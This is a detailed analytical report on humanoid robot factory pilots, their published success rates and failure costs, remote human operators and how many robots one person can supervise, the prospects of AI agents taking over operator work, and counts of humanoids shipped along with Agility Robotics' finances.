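| 99.99% | 0.028 | 36 hours | 80% |

The last column assumes that failures happen at random, but real faults often cluster because one bent tray or loose camera can spoil many cycles in a row. AGIBOT's figures are also limits rather than averages, since the cycle time is the fastest it reached and the success rate could be anywhere above 99%.

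AGIBOT (2026) reported on its website in April that its robots in the tablet factory had a success rate of "over 99%". A version of the same announcement carried by the Australian news agency AAP gives the rate as "over 99.9%". Both versions say the robots handle 310 units an hour. At that speed, the first success rate allows up to about three failures an hour, while the second allows up to about one every three hours.

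A robot can recover from some failures without a person, for example by picking up a part that slipped. If one failure in ten needs a person, a robot with a 99% success rate at the Joyson pace would need help every 3.6 hours, as often as a 99.9% robot that could never recover by itself. A buyer would therefore want to know how many failures the robot recovers from alone, but the companies behind these pilots seldom disclose this.

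### What one failure costs

If the robot drops a part and moves on to the next one, it loses 13 seconds and perhaps the part. Three such failures an hour would lower hourly throughput from 277 parts to about 274, which most factories could accept.

Stopping the line is far more expensive. The robots at the tablet factory work within a system of dozens of people, and one malfunction can disrupt the whole line, says Li Long, who manages the robotics business at Longcheer, the electronics manufacturer that owns the factory (Zhang, 2026, *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*, Yicai). IndustryWeek's *Flexibility Fuels BMW's Unique Manufacturing Model*, written when the assembly hall that opened in 2010 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, was new, reports that the plant could fine a late supplier up to $2,000 a minute. If every failure at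 the Joyson pace stopped such a plant for two minutes at that rate, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time would cost about $11,000 an hour, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time about $1,100. These are upper-end estimates, because the fine is a maximum and a penalty for lateness isn't the same as the cost of a stopped line.

Stocks of parts limit the disruption when a robot stops. The same plant usually kept enough parts for two to four hours, so a robot that fills carts ahead of time can stop for ten minutes without anyone on the line noticing, but a robot that loads the welding station has no stock to cover a stop.

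Downtime also raises the hourly cost of a rented robot. Agility Robotics charges about $8,500 a month for a Digit, whether or not the robot is working. Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, an investor's analysis of the company's financial filing, estimates that a Digit must work about 330 hours a month, or roughly two shifts a day, to match the cost of warehouse labour, which comes to about $26 an hour. If it stood idle for a third of those hours, each working hour would cost about $39.

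### Figure at BMW

BMW's Spartanburg plant hosted the factory trial with the most detailed targets, but BMW and Figure, the robot's supplier, at first described the trial differently. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesman told Fortune (2025) that only one Figure robot worked in the plant at a time. Until some time in March, it practised picking up and placing parts outside production hours. It then did the same job during production.

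The F.02 robot's job at BMW was to take three sheet-metal parts from a rack and place them on a fixture, where other robots welded them together. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists the three targets the company set. The robot had to finish a cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. It had to place all three parts correctly, within a tolerance of 5 millimetres, in more than 99% of cycles per shift. It also had to complete each shift without anyone needing to pause or reset it.

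Figure published these targets without saying how often the robot met them. At 84 seconds a cycle, a ten-hour shift has about 428 cycles, so a 99% success rate allows four failed loads. The robot could meet both that target and the target of no interventions only if it corrected its own bad loads, or if a worker could correct one without this counting as pausing or resetting the robot.

Figure reports that its robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours of running. At three parts a cycle, that is about 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds. The robot loaded only a little over half as many parts as it could have at its target of 84 seconds a cycle. This doesn't prove that it missed the target, because the running time may include waiting for the welding station. Figure says there were few hardware failures, and that the forearm, which packs three joints and their wiring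 into a small space, failed most often. It redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model.

BMW confirms the 30,000 cars. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, BMW's own announcement, says the pilot showed that humanoids can do precise, repeatable work safely, but gives no failure or intervention figures. BMW has since brought in the newer model, Figure 03, to sort parts into carts. Parts can arrive shifted or partly hidden, and the robot has to step and pull a heavy cart as it works. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes this as a demonstration and also gives no performance figures.

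### AGIBOT at Longcheer

The best published record belongs to AGIBOT's G2 robots at Longcheer's factory in Nanchang, China. They take tablets off a conveyor, place them in test equipment and sort the good from the faulty. From 23 to 28 June 2026, AGIBOT livestreamed eight of them at work. AGIBOT (2026) counted 64,828 tasks in more than 64 hours, with a success rate of 99.99%.

That rate implies about six or seven failures, or anywhere from three to ten allowing for rounding. The eight robots together would have failed about once every ten hours, and a single robot about once every 80 hours if all eight worked the whole time. AGIBOT doesn't define a task, and the line produced 17,625 tablets, so there were more than three tasks per tablet. In Zhang's Yicai report, the 99.99% refers to tablets, which would mean about two failures.

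Other accounts disagree on how long the robots worked. China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes around-the-clock operation, which would come to 144 hours over six days. Another AGIBOT announcement gives about 100 cumulative hours. Zhang reports that the robots worked the factory's hours, from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., which comes to 66 hours and fits the company's closing total.

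Early in the livestream, one robot lost its connection to the test equipment, two tablets ended up stacked together, and a person had to intervene. The robot reported the fault, switched to another test station and was working again about two minutes later. The success rate briefly fell to about 99.96%. The cause was the connection between two machines rather than the robot's grip or vision. This is the only human intervention in these pilots that a published account describes from start to finish.

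AGIBOT's April announcement comes closest to measuring interventions over time. It reported downtime losses of less than 4% over more than 140 hours, with "minimal human intervention". That percentage doesn't show how often the robots stopped, and the number of robots one person can supervise depends on that. A two-minute stop after every 48 minutes of work makes 4% downtime, and so does a 20-minute stop after every eight hours of work. The first pattern requires someone to stay near the robot, but with the second, one technician could look after a whole hall.

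The record also took a lot of preparation. The robots began on a secondary line in December 2025 and moved to the main line in March. Between then and the livestream, engineers from both companies fixed about 60 problems, including sensor errors that made robots collide and communication mismatches that caused commands to be lost. Li, who as the customer has reason to be frank, said that the robots must match the pace of human workers while staying highly reliable. He called that "the key problem we still need to solve".

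### Pilots with lower success rates or no published rate

Siemens tested HMND 01, a wheeled humanoid made by the British company Humanoid, at one of its electronics factories. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens' Erlangen plant* (2026) reports that the robot was doing live logistics work. It moved 60 containers an hour, worked for more than eight hours and succeeded in more than 90% of its attempts to pick up and place a container. Siemens says the robot met every target. This is a customer's account, which makes it more useful than a supplier's, but Siemens also sells the software that links such robots to a factory and presented the project jointly with Humanoid and Nvidia. Siemens gives uptime in hours, not as a share of the schedule, so the figure doesn't show how often the robot stopped during those hours.

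In March 2026 two Xiaomi humanoid robots, which the company's chief executive called interns, fitted nuts in its car plant with a cycle time of 76 seconds. They succeeded 90.2% of the time over three hours, according to the *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*, a list of such trials by the market researcher New Market Pitch.

Agility's Digit has worked much longer, but the company has disclosed less about its performance. By November 2025, Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO, according to Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025). The count began in June 2024, according to New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026), so the average is about 270 containers per weekday. The Siemens robot would move that many in four and a half hours. The total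 comes from Agility, not GXO, and Agility doesn't give the speed, uptime or number of robots at the site.

Agility reported in its filing to sell shares that its Digit robots have logged more than 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). This figure deserves more trust than one in an advertisement because a company can face legal consequences for false statements in such a filing. The hours show that customers keep the robots running, but a robot can log operating hours with a worker beside it.

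The table shows how often each robot would fail if its published figures held steady. Where a company gave only a minimum success rate, the interval between failures is also a minimum.

| Pilot | Who published the figures | Pace | Success rate | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW | Figure | 84 seconds a cycle (target) | Over 99% (target) | At least 2.3 hours, if it met the targets |
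| G2, Joyson | AGIBOT | 12.97 seconds at best | Over 99% | At least 22 minutes |
| G2, Longcheer, June 2026 | AGIBOT | About 1,000 tasks an hour for eight robots | 99.99% | About 10 hours for the whole group |
| HMND 01, Siemens | Siemens | 60 moves an hour | Over 90% | At least 10 minutes |
| Xiaomi's own plant | Xiaomi | 76 seconds a cycle | 90.2% | About 13 minutes |
| Digit, GXO | Agility | Not given | Not given | Unknown |

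No independent body measured any of these robots. The figures also don't show which robot is best, because each company decided what counted as success and the tasks differ. For example, sliding a tablet into a test slot that is always in the same place is easier to repeat than driving a nut.

### Speed against a human worker

In a ten-hour parcel-sorting contest run by Figure, a human intern sorted 12,924 boxes and a Figure 03 humanoid sorted 12,732, according to Asia Economy's *Three Shifts of Eight Hours, No Food or Sleep for 200 Hours*. The robot was 1.5% behind, at about 2.8 seconds a box. The intern's arms ached by the end, while the robot could have continued. In a separate test, Figure 03 sorted 250,000 packages in 200 hours, or 1,250 an hour, close to its pace in the contest.

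TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports that Adcock claimed "zero failures" for the first day of a livestreamed sorting run. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University, watched the stream and saw packages placed with the barcode facing the wrong way and one knocked off the conveyor. Both can be right if Adcock meant that the robots never stopped, but a warehouse would also count the misplaced packages as failures, since a scanner can't read a barcode on the wrong side and someone has to turn the package over.

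The contest therefore shows that the robot nearly matched a person at handling boxes, but not whether it sorted them as accurately, because nobody published either contestant's errors. Howard also noted that the robots did only one small part of a sorting centre's work and did not handle exceptions, which take up people's time when a machine does the routine part.

### A robot with nobody nearby

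In all these factories, people work near the robots and can free one that gets stuck. An AI agent that hires a robot in an empty building would have to send for someone. The average uptime is

uptime = T ÷ (T + R)

where T is the working time between interventions and R is how long a rescue takes. A robot that needs rescuing after every two hours of work, or about four times a shift, has an uptime of 98% if a colleague frees it in two minutes. If someone has to drive over and takes an hour, its uptime falls to 67%. If nobody comes until morning, the robot does two hours of work a night.

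The agent could make some of the rescues itself by looking through the cameras, retrying a failed grasp or sending the robot to another station, as AGIBOT's robot did. If it corrected failed movements at the Joyson task as often as GPT-6 Astra did in the tests that Du and colleagues collected, about three failures an hour at a 99% success rate would become slightly more than one. This estimate is optimistic because the tests gave the model far more time than a production line would, and an agent can't separate two stacked tablets beyond the robot's reach or replace a broken forearm.

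An agent might want only an hour's work, though, which is 60 moves at the Siemens pace. If any failure ended the job, a robot with a 90% success rate would almost never finish, one with 99% would finish 55% of the time, and one with 99.9% would finish 94% of the time. If the robot could skip a missed container and carry on, even the 90% robot would move about 54 of the 60. So a robot that fails several times a shift could already serve an agent on an empty site, provided that failures don't block the next step, break anything valuable or put anyone at risk. Moving stock overnight behind a locked door meets those conditions, but loading a welding station or clearing a table in someone's home does not.

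The agent also has to request a task that the robot already performs well. Li told Yicai that engineers still have to train the robots for every new application. AGIBOT's first workstation took about four months to go live, according to China Daily, and copies took one to two weeks each. An agent that ordered a copy of an existing job could expect a success rate near the published one, but no company in these pilots has published a success rate for a robot's first weeks on a new task.

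## Remote human operators and whether software can take their place

When a shelf-stocking robot in a Tokyo convenience store drops a can, a worker in Manila can put on a headset and use the robot's arm to pick it up. The worker sees through the robot's cameras and sends commands over a network, much as an AI agent would. Whether software could replace the worker depends on how detailed the commands are, how quickly they have to arrive and how often the robot needs them.

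### Steering, pointing and answering

Full teleoperation demands the most from the operator, who supplies every movement. The robotics company 1X uses people in Quest 3 virtual-reality headsets to operate its home humanoid, NEO, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. The headset shows the robot's surroundings, and software converts the operator's hand movements into targets for the robot's hands. 1X also uses these sessions to train NEO's neural network. In another common set-up, the operator moves a pair of small arms with the same joints as the robot's, and the robot copies their joint angles.

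Movement commands take little bandwidth. If a robot needs 20 joint targets 50 times a second, at four bytes each, the commands take 32 kilobits a second. One high-definition video stream usually takes a few megabits a second, around a hundred times as much, and the operator needs it without gaps. Delay is harder to fix. If a picture takes 250 milliseconds to reach the operator and the command takes another 250 to reach the robot, a hand moving at 20 centimetres a second travels 10 centimetres before a correction arrives. Operators therefore have to move slowly, or pause after each movement to see the result.

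A robot that finds its own way can work over a much slower connection. The operator marks a point on a map and the robot drives there, so the command takes only a few bytes, and a delay of several seconds just makes the robot start that much later. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team of robots built to explore underground with very little human help. At the first field event, the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong kind of object or the wrong location. The engineers later added a joystick and a way to set goal points by hand, so the supervisor could send a robot to inspect a place more closely.

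Remote robotaxi staff mostly answer questions from the cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote staff don't watch the cars continuously. A car requests information, and its driving software can use or reject the answer. Some of Waymo's American staff could also make a stopped car creep forward at 2 miles an hour, but the company told Congress this had never happened outside training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour.

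The Tesla figure comes from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Markey's office, which collected answers from seven American companies. Their average one-way delays ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility gave a worst case of 500. The senator's staff cite research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but they found no research or federal standard that sets a delay limit for remote advice. Several companies said that a car that can't reach remote staff in time will usually pull over and stop.

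### How many robots one person can look after

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise at once, depends on two quantities. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call them neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot keeps making acceptable progress without attention, and interaction effort (IE), which is roughly the time a person then spends on it. One robot takes up a share IE / (IE + NT) of the person's time, and fan-out is the inverse:

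fan-out = (NT + IE) / IE = NT / IE + 1

If a robot works alone for 30 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, its fan-out, the number of such robots one operator can run, is 30 / 2 + 1 = 16. In each 32-minute cycle the operator spends two minutes on that robot and has time for 15 others. Doubling the time alone to an hour raises fan-out to 31, and so does halving the help to one minute. Under full teleoperation a robot spends almost no time working alone, so one person runs one robot.

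Sixteen robots is an upper limit, because it assumes that they stop one at a time. If the stops and the lengths of the rescues vary at random around these averages, standard queueing formulas show that a stopped robot waits more than five minutes on average for the operator, and only about 13 of the 16 robots are working at any moment. With eight robots, the average wait falls to a little over a minute, but the operator is idle about half the time. Real stops can bunch together even more, as they did when dark traffic lights in San Francisco made many Waymo cars send requests at once.

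Interaction effort also grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and turning the plan into commands. The first two take longer in a larger fleet. Software can pick the next robot, but an operator who doesn't know why the software chose it may need more time to work out what is wrong. Olsen and Goodrich think understanding the robot's situation is probably the biggest limit on fan-out, whatever the robots can do. An operator who distrusts the robots also steps in sooner.

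Experiments have produced low estimates of fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once. In *Plan or not* (2014), people worked with a remote robot on a search-and-rescue task while solving puzzles, so that the researchers could measure how much attention the robot took. The fan-out was 1.66 when the robot couldn't plan for itself and 2.30 when it could. Olsen and Wood described how to measure fan-out in *Fan-out*. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of extra robots in their simulated search levelled off at about eight per person. The robots in these tests were far simpler than today's, but people still have to catch up on each robot's situation before they can help it.

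More human attention can also hurt a robot's performance. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) cites earlier research in which operators contributed to more than half of robot failures. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes search-and-rescue trials in which operators sometimes helped, by redirecting robots to cover more ground or cross difficult terrain, and sometimes were unnecessary or did harm. To replace an operator well, software would therefore also have to detect when not to intervene.

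### Robots and operators at four companies

Companies publish the size of their fleets more readily than the number of people behind them.

| Company | Robots | Remote staff | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, robotaxis | About 3,000 | About 70 on duty | About 43 |
| Telexistence, shop robots | In over 300 shops | About 60 | Between 5 and 50 |
| Serve Robotics, pavement delivery | 2,000 | Not published | Not published |
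| 1X, home humanoids | First deliveries due in 2026 | Not published | 1 while an expert steers |

Waymo's figure of 43 cars per remote worker overstates how many moving cars each worker supports, because some of the 3,000 cars are parked at any given time. Staff time per ride is a better measure. With 70 people on duty at all times, remote staff work 11,760 hours a week, while the cars provide more than 400,000 rides. Each ride therefore uses at most about 1.8 minutes of remote staff time, including time spent waiting for requests, which is much less than a driver would spend. This figure doesn't show how often a car needs help, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office.

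Telexistence's robots restock drinks in the back rooms of FamilyMart and Lawson stores in Tokyo. About 60 people at Astro Robotics in Manila monitor them day and night, according to a Rest of World report quoted in Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*. If all 60 worked at the same time, each would cover about five stores. If the 60 cover every shift and each works 40 hours a week, about 14 are on duty at a time, each covering about 21 stores. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* says one operator supervises up to 50 robots.

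The operators step in about 4% of the time, according to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*. If that means 4% of each robot's working minutes, one person can cover at most 25 busy robots. Covering fifty would be possible only if many of the robots were idle, or if the 4% is a share of drinks rather than minutes and each intervention is short.

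Serve completed 99.9% of its deliveries in the third quarter of 2026, its chief executive said in NewsBreak's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). A delivery can count as complete even if a remote worker helped the robot, and BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* notes that there is no public remote-assistance rate for Serve's deliveries. When asked on a 2025 call whether the ratio of people to robots had improved, management gave no number, according to StatementDog's *Serve Robotics Inc (SERV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). The company now says that better autonomy is reducing its staffing costs, but not by how much.

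1X provides the least information about what its robot can do without an operator. *1X NEO home robot launches at 20k* (TBPN Digest, 2025) quotes the company telling customers that NEO "works autonomously by default" and that they can book a 1X expert to guide it through an unfamiliar chore. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO, an operator controlled every action. 1X plans to deliver NEO by December 2026 but hasn't specified which chores it will do without help, according to *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* (OODAloop, 2026).

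Fully teleoperating every NEO would quickly use up what customers pay. Live in the Future, a blog, divides the monthly subscription into $16.63 a day and assumes that operators earn $20 an hour. The subscription would then cover about 50 minutes of an operator's time a day, with nothing left to pay for the robot. 1X therefore has to keep the sessions short or make most of them unnecessary.

### Temporary trainers or permanent staff

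1X presents remote operation as a stage on the way to autonomy. According to Particle News' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot*, the company says that operating NEO in people's homes will speed up the robot's training. According to Slashdot's summary, the Manila operators' work also trains AI systems that would make the operators unnecessary.

Others think the remote labour is itself the product. A Tokyo Metropolitan Government (2019) publication described a scenario in which robots staff convenience stores and their operators live abroad, in enough time zones to keep the shops open around the clock. An article in The Robot Report argues that 1X should sell NEO as a way for people to work remotely in homes, hotels and care facilities. Outsource Accelerator's *Remote Filipino Workforce Rescue Famed Japanese Convenience Stores* claims that full automation will never happen, but its publisher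 promotes offshore staffing and so has an interest in that outcome.

If operators were temporary, each one should look after more robots over time. Telexistence comes closest to allowing that comparison. According to the South China Morning Post, the company was already describing its robots as largely autonomous in 2022, with remote piloting as a fallback. Nvidia, whose processors stream the video to the operators, put automatic restocking at more than 98% in an early account of the system. The later figure is 96%, but the robots haven't necessarily got worse, because the early figure counts successful restocking and the later one may count time. Still, after several years of data collection, about 60 people were working as remote pilots.

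Their wages help explain why. At $315 a month, the top of the range Slashdot gives, 60 operators cost $18,900 a month, or about $63 a shop. Telexistence says each robot replaces one to three hours of human work a day, so its customers already get most of the benefit. Removing the last operators would save about $2 per shop per day. 1X employs its experts in the United States, so it has a much stronger reason to replace them.

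The number of operators can also grow while each robot needs less help. If Waymo's fleet grew tenfold and each person could serve five times as many cars, the company would need twice as many people. Operator jobs would then look permanent, even as the cost of operators per car fell. A company has to keep somebody on duty as long as its cars can get into situations that only a person can resolve.

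### The console as an opening for an agent

A remote operator's console combines the cameras, the controls and any limits the company has set. An AI agent with a login could use the same console without anyone redesigning the robot. Experiments with general models suggest which parts of the operator's job it could do.

| What the operator does | Nearest result with an AI agent | What is missing |
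|---|---|---|
| Sends the robot to a place | An agent directed the mobile robot Sancho through tool calls | Little, if the robot avoids obstacles by itself |
| Chooses the next step for a trained policy | GPT-6 Astra planned the steps in simulation, and 79.1% of attempts succeeded | Knowledge of which instructions the policy can follow |
| Recovers a dropped or tipped object | Astra stood a fallen tube upright with a real arm | Speed, and safety checks that don't rely on the model |
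| Steers a moving machine | None at the speed required | Reactions within a fraction of a second |
| Deals with a crash | None | People on the road, and someone with authority |

General models are slow, but a robot that can safely wait for a distracted person can also wait for a slow model. Olsen and Goodrich observe that a robot on a slow link has the same problem as a robot whose operator is busy elsewhere, so methods that help with one help with the other. In one simulated benchmark, Astra's calls took about three minutes per attempt. If a rescue took three minutes instead of two, the robot that works for 30 minutes at a time would be working 91% of the time rather than 94%.

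Software also avoids the limit Olsen and Goodrich consider most important, because a company can run a separate copy of the model for every robot. No copy has to switch between robots and catch up, and ten robots that stop together can all get help at once if there is enough computing power. The cost per rescue then replaces fan-out as the measure to watch.

At current prices, software costs more than the operators in Manila. A busy shop needs to restock more than 1,000 drinks a day, according to Telexistence, so the 4% that need recovering come to about 40. Astra packed objects into a box with a real arm for about 62 cents each. If recovering a drink cost the same, the model would cost about $25 a day per shop, compared with about $2 for the operators. The difference is much smaller for an American operator, because Astra's computing cost roughly $21 to $45 per hour of work and a company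 pays for it only while the robot needs it. Falling model prices would therefore threaten the jobs of 1X's experts well before those of Telexistence's operators.

A company might let an agent answer first and pass on only what it can't solve. This reduces human time by less than it reduces the number of requests that reach a person. Suppose the rescues in the earlier example take two minutes on average, with half taking 30 seconds and the other half three and a half minutes. If the agent handles all the short ones, each robot needs a person only once an hour, but for three and a half minutes. Fan-out rises from 16 to just 18. The company can reduce its staff substantially only if the agent solves the slow cases.

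Some of those cases need a physical presence. Waymo's emergency team in the United States responds to collisions, deals with the police and arranges towing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A model could make the phone calls, but a tow-truck driver still has to come. Live steering is out of reach because of the delay. Astra took an average of 18.3 seconds to give one answer in simulation, and a Tesla moving at 10 miles an hour would travel about 80 metres in that time.

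Legal responsibility is harder to transfer to software than most of the operators' commands. Waymo requires all its remote staff to hold a driver's licence, which a model can't get. Senator Markey's office objects that the half who work in the Philippines hold local licences rather than American ones. Markey is working on legislation that would strictly limit how companies use remote operators, according to a statement from his office.

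The companies assured the senator that a car would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. A company that gave the worker's job to an AI agent would still depend on the car to catch the agent's mistakes.

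## How many robots exist, what they do and who can hire one

Telexistence and 1X own or support the robots that an agent might one day control for them. An agent working for anyone else would first have to find a robot, and published counts of the most likely candidates differ by a factor of nearly three.

### Five counts of humanoids

No organisation counts general-purpose robots as a group, so humanoids are the closest category with figures. In its first count of humanoids, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, found that about 7,000 were sold worldwide in 2025 for industrial and professional service use, according to The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). The IFR counts a robot as humanoid if it looks human-like and works autonomously in places designed for people, even if it has no legs. It leaves out consumer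 and military humanoids and classifies medical robots separately.

Other totals for 2025 are higher. International Business Times Australia's *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026) reports 13,317 shipped but doesn't name who counted them. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), Alex Zhou, who founded the robotics company LinkerBot, told Bloomberg that customers installed about 20,000 and that only the low thousands were working. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) cites a count by the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES of more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, which exceeds all of these full-year figures.

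| Count | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 | 2025 | Sales for industrial and professional use, with or without legs, no consumer or military robots | IFR, in The Business Times |
| 13,317 | 2025 | Shipments worldwide, from an unnamed tracker | International Business Times Australia |
| About 16,000 | 2025 | Production, as an estimate | Denain and Rivière |
| About 20,000 | 2025 | Robots installed, working or not, as one executive's estimate | Zhou, in Nexithon Technologies |
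| Over 22,000 | January to June 2026 | Shipments over six months | Yu |

Shipments from the two largest makers show that the IFR uses a narrower definition. According to International Business Times Australia, AGIBOT shipped 5,168 humanoids in 2025 and Unitree shipped 4,200. Their combined total of 9,368 is a third more than the IFR's total for the whole world. The IFR may have excluded some of these robots because they went to consumers, and others because a person steers them, which would fail its autonomy test. The IFR also depends on data from suppliers and national associations, so it could miss a maker that didn't report.

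Zhou's 20,000 is harder to reconcile with 13,317 shipped. Customers can't install many more robots in a year than makers ship, so either one figure is wrong or Zhou counts machines that the tracker leaves out. The 2026 total is easier to believe because one maker accounts for much of it. AGIBOT made its 10,000th robot in late March, three months after its 5,000th, and Yicai reported the 15,000th at the end of June. That is about 10,000 robots in half a year, nearly half of the DIGITIMES total. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Up 300%*, puts shipments at "up to" 30,000 by August, which is consistent with that pace.

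All of these numbers are small compared with those for ordinary industrial robots. Factories installed 542,076 industrial robots in 2024, according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025), and 603,000 in 2025, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026). The 2025 figure is about 86 for every humanoid in the IFR's count. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that 59% of the robots installed in 2025 were in China and that the number in operation reached a record 5 million.

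Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, of which 117,000 were for transport and logistics, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). Most industrial and professional service robots do one kind of work. For example, a welding arm can't leave its fenced area, and a transport cart has no hand to pick things up.

### Laboratories, shows and a few factory jobs

Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work. Research institutions bought some, and companies bought others to generate data for AI models. A robot used for data may repeat one chore all day under an operator's control, but it produces only recordings.

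Zhou says that most of the robots not used for work were bought for entertainment. In August 2026 China held games where humanoid robots ran and boxed. International Business Times Australia also lists retail, education and elder care among the uses makers report, but gives no numbers for them.

HSBC's Helen Fang, who visited suppliers around the World Robotics Conference in Beijing, puts about 50% of Chinese demand in factories, 30% in government and private programmes and 20% in exhibitions and demonstrations. Half of Chinese demand would be far more than Zhou's low thousands of working machines. Part of the difference may be that Fang describes 2026 and Zhou 2025. A bigger reason is probably that some robots in factories are there to collect data or take part in trials. Bieller says carmakers, among the most important early buyers, run pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit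 numbers of robots in their plants". Suppliers also have a reason to stress factory orders when a bank's analyst visits.

The paid factory jobs are narrow, and each consists mostly of moving an object from one known place to another. Besides the pilots with tablets, nuts and car parts, Nexithon Technologies mentions robots from Aitu that separate pieces of fabric for sewing. They succeed 97% of the time and should pay for themselves in 18 months, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. In the United States, the agricultural-equipment maker AGCO plans to have Digit sort parts and carry containers at its Kansas factory in 2027, according to DonanımHaber's *İlk kez bir insansı robot şirketi halka arz oldu* (2026).

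### Agility's order book and its revenue

Agility Robotics has published more about its business than its American rivals because it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026. It took in $174,362 in the first six months of that year and sold no robots, according to Nexithon Technologies' account of the company's filings. At Agility's list price of $8,500 a month, this revenue would pay for one robot for about 20 months, or three to four robots for the half-year.

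More robots than that were probably at work, because the list price applies to the coming model, Digit 5, and customers may have paid less for earlier ones. GXO, Agility's flagship customer, has three robots, according to Agility's October slides. The parts maker Schaeffler says three work in its American plants, but Agility's slides list eight. Toyota's Canadian factories had contracted for seven and were installing three in April. The named customers therefore had between 9 and 18 Digits.

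Agility's accounts suggest a larger fleet. Sankar notes that the company valued its property and equipment, mainly robots placed with customers, at $15.9 million at the end of 2025. Even if each robot had cost $500,000 to build, more than three times the target for Digit 5, that sum could cover about 30. Some may be at sites Agility hasn't named, but nobody outside the company can tell how many are working.

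The number of sites is uncertain too. Agility counts nine, but its announcement, which I-Connect007 carried, refers to "deployment commitments across nine customer facilities", so some of them may not have robots yet.

Most of Agility's $1.8 million in revenue in 2025 came from selling robots, mainly to its own investors. One unnamed investor agreed to pay $1,050,000 for five robots. By Sankar's reading, that investor and another accounted for nearly two thirds of the year's revenue. Their purchases are weaker evidence of demand than purchases by unrelated customers, because investors also benefit in other ways if the company does well.

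The same caution applies to the order Agility promotes most, worth more than $300 million. A single customer, also a related party according to Nexithon Technologies, would rent 1,000 Digit 5 robots for three years. GeekWire reports that Agility hasn't named the customer and that the sum depends on Agility reaching milestones. These include how fast the robot works, how long it runs without stopping and how accurately it places objects, according to DonanımHaber.

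Agility is also giving the customer warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a set price, and more of them take effect as more robots go to work. Dividing the order by 1,000 robots and three years gives $100,000 per robot per year, close to the list price. But the customer gets part of that back through the warrants, so the robots' work is worth less to it than that figure suggests. Agility had built about ten Digit 5 robots by November.

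GXO is a better test because it is a large repeat customer. It plans to add Digits at two more warehouses in early 2027, though its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that the company hasn't yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years. GXO also rents from Reflex Robotics, and in November it signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 robots over four years from a third maker, Apptronik. GXO seems to expect humanoids to become useful but doesn't yet know which maker's will.

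### What a rental contract covers

Agility Robotics offers Digit 5 for sale or as a service. Under a robot-as-a-service contract, the supplier owns the robot, sets it up at the customer's site, repairs it and charges a fixed monthly fee. Agility says its logistics contract with GXO was the first such deal for a humanoid.

Agility runs a programme that helps companies evaluate and prepare for humanoid robots. Before a robot arrives, someone has to check where people walk, how high the shelves are and whether the wireless network covers the whole site. Models of Agility's Digit robot before the fifth need safety barriers, according to Krishna (2026), in *Agility Robotics Becomes First US Humanoid Robotics Company to Go Public*, so an installer also has to close off part of the floor. The customer pays a deployment fee of about $25,000 for all this, and Agility expects to spend about $15,000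 on delivery and installation.

The monthly fee covers the robot, its software and its maintenance. Agility expects servicing to cost about $15,000 a year per robot. Sankar points out that no other company could take over that work, because Agility owns the design. If Agility failed, its customers would soon have machines that nobody could maintain.

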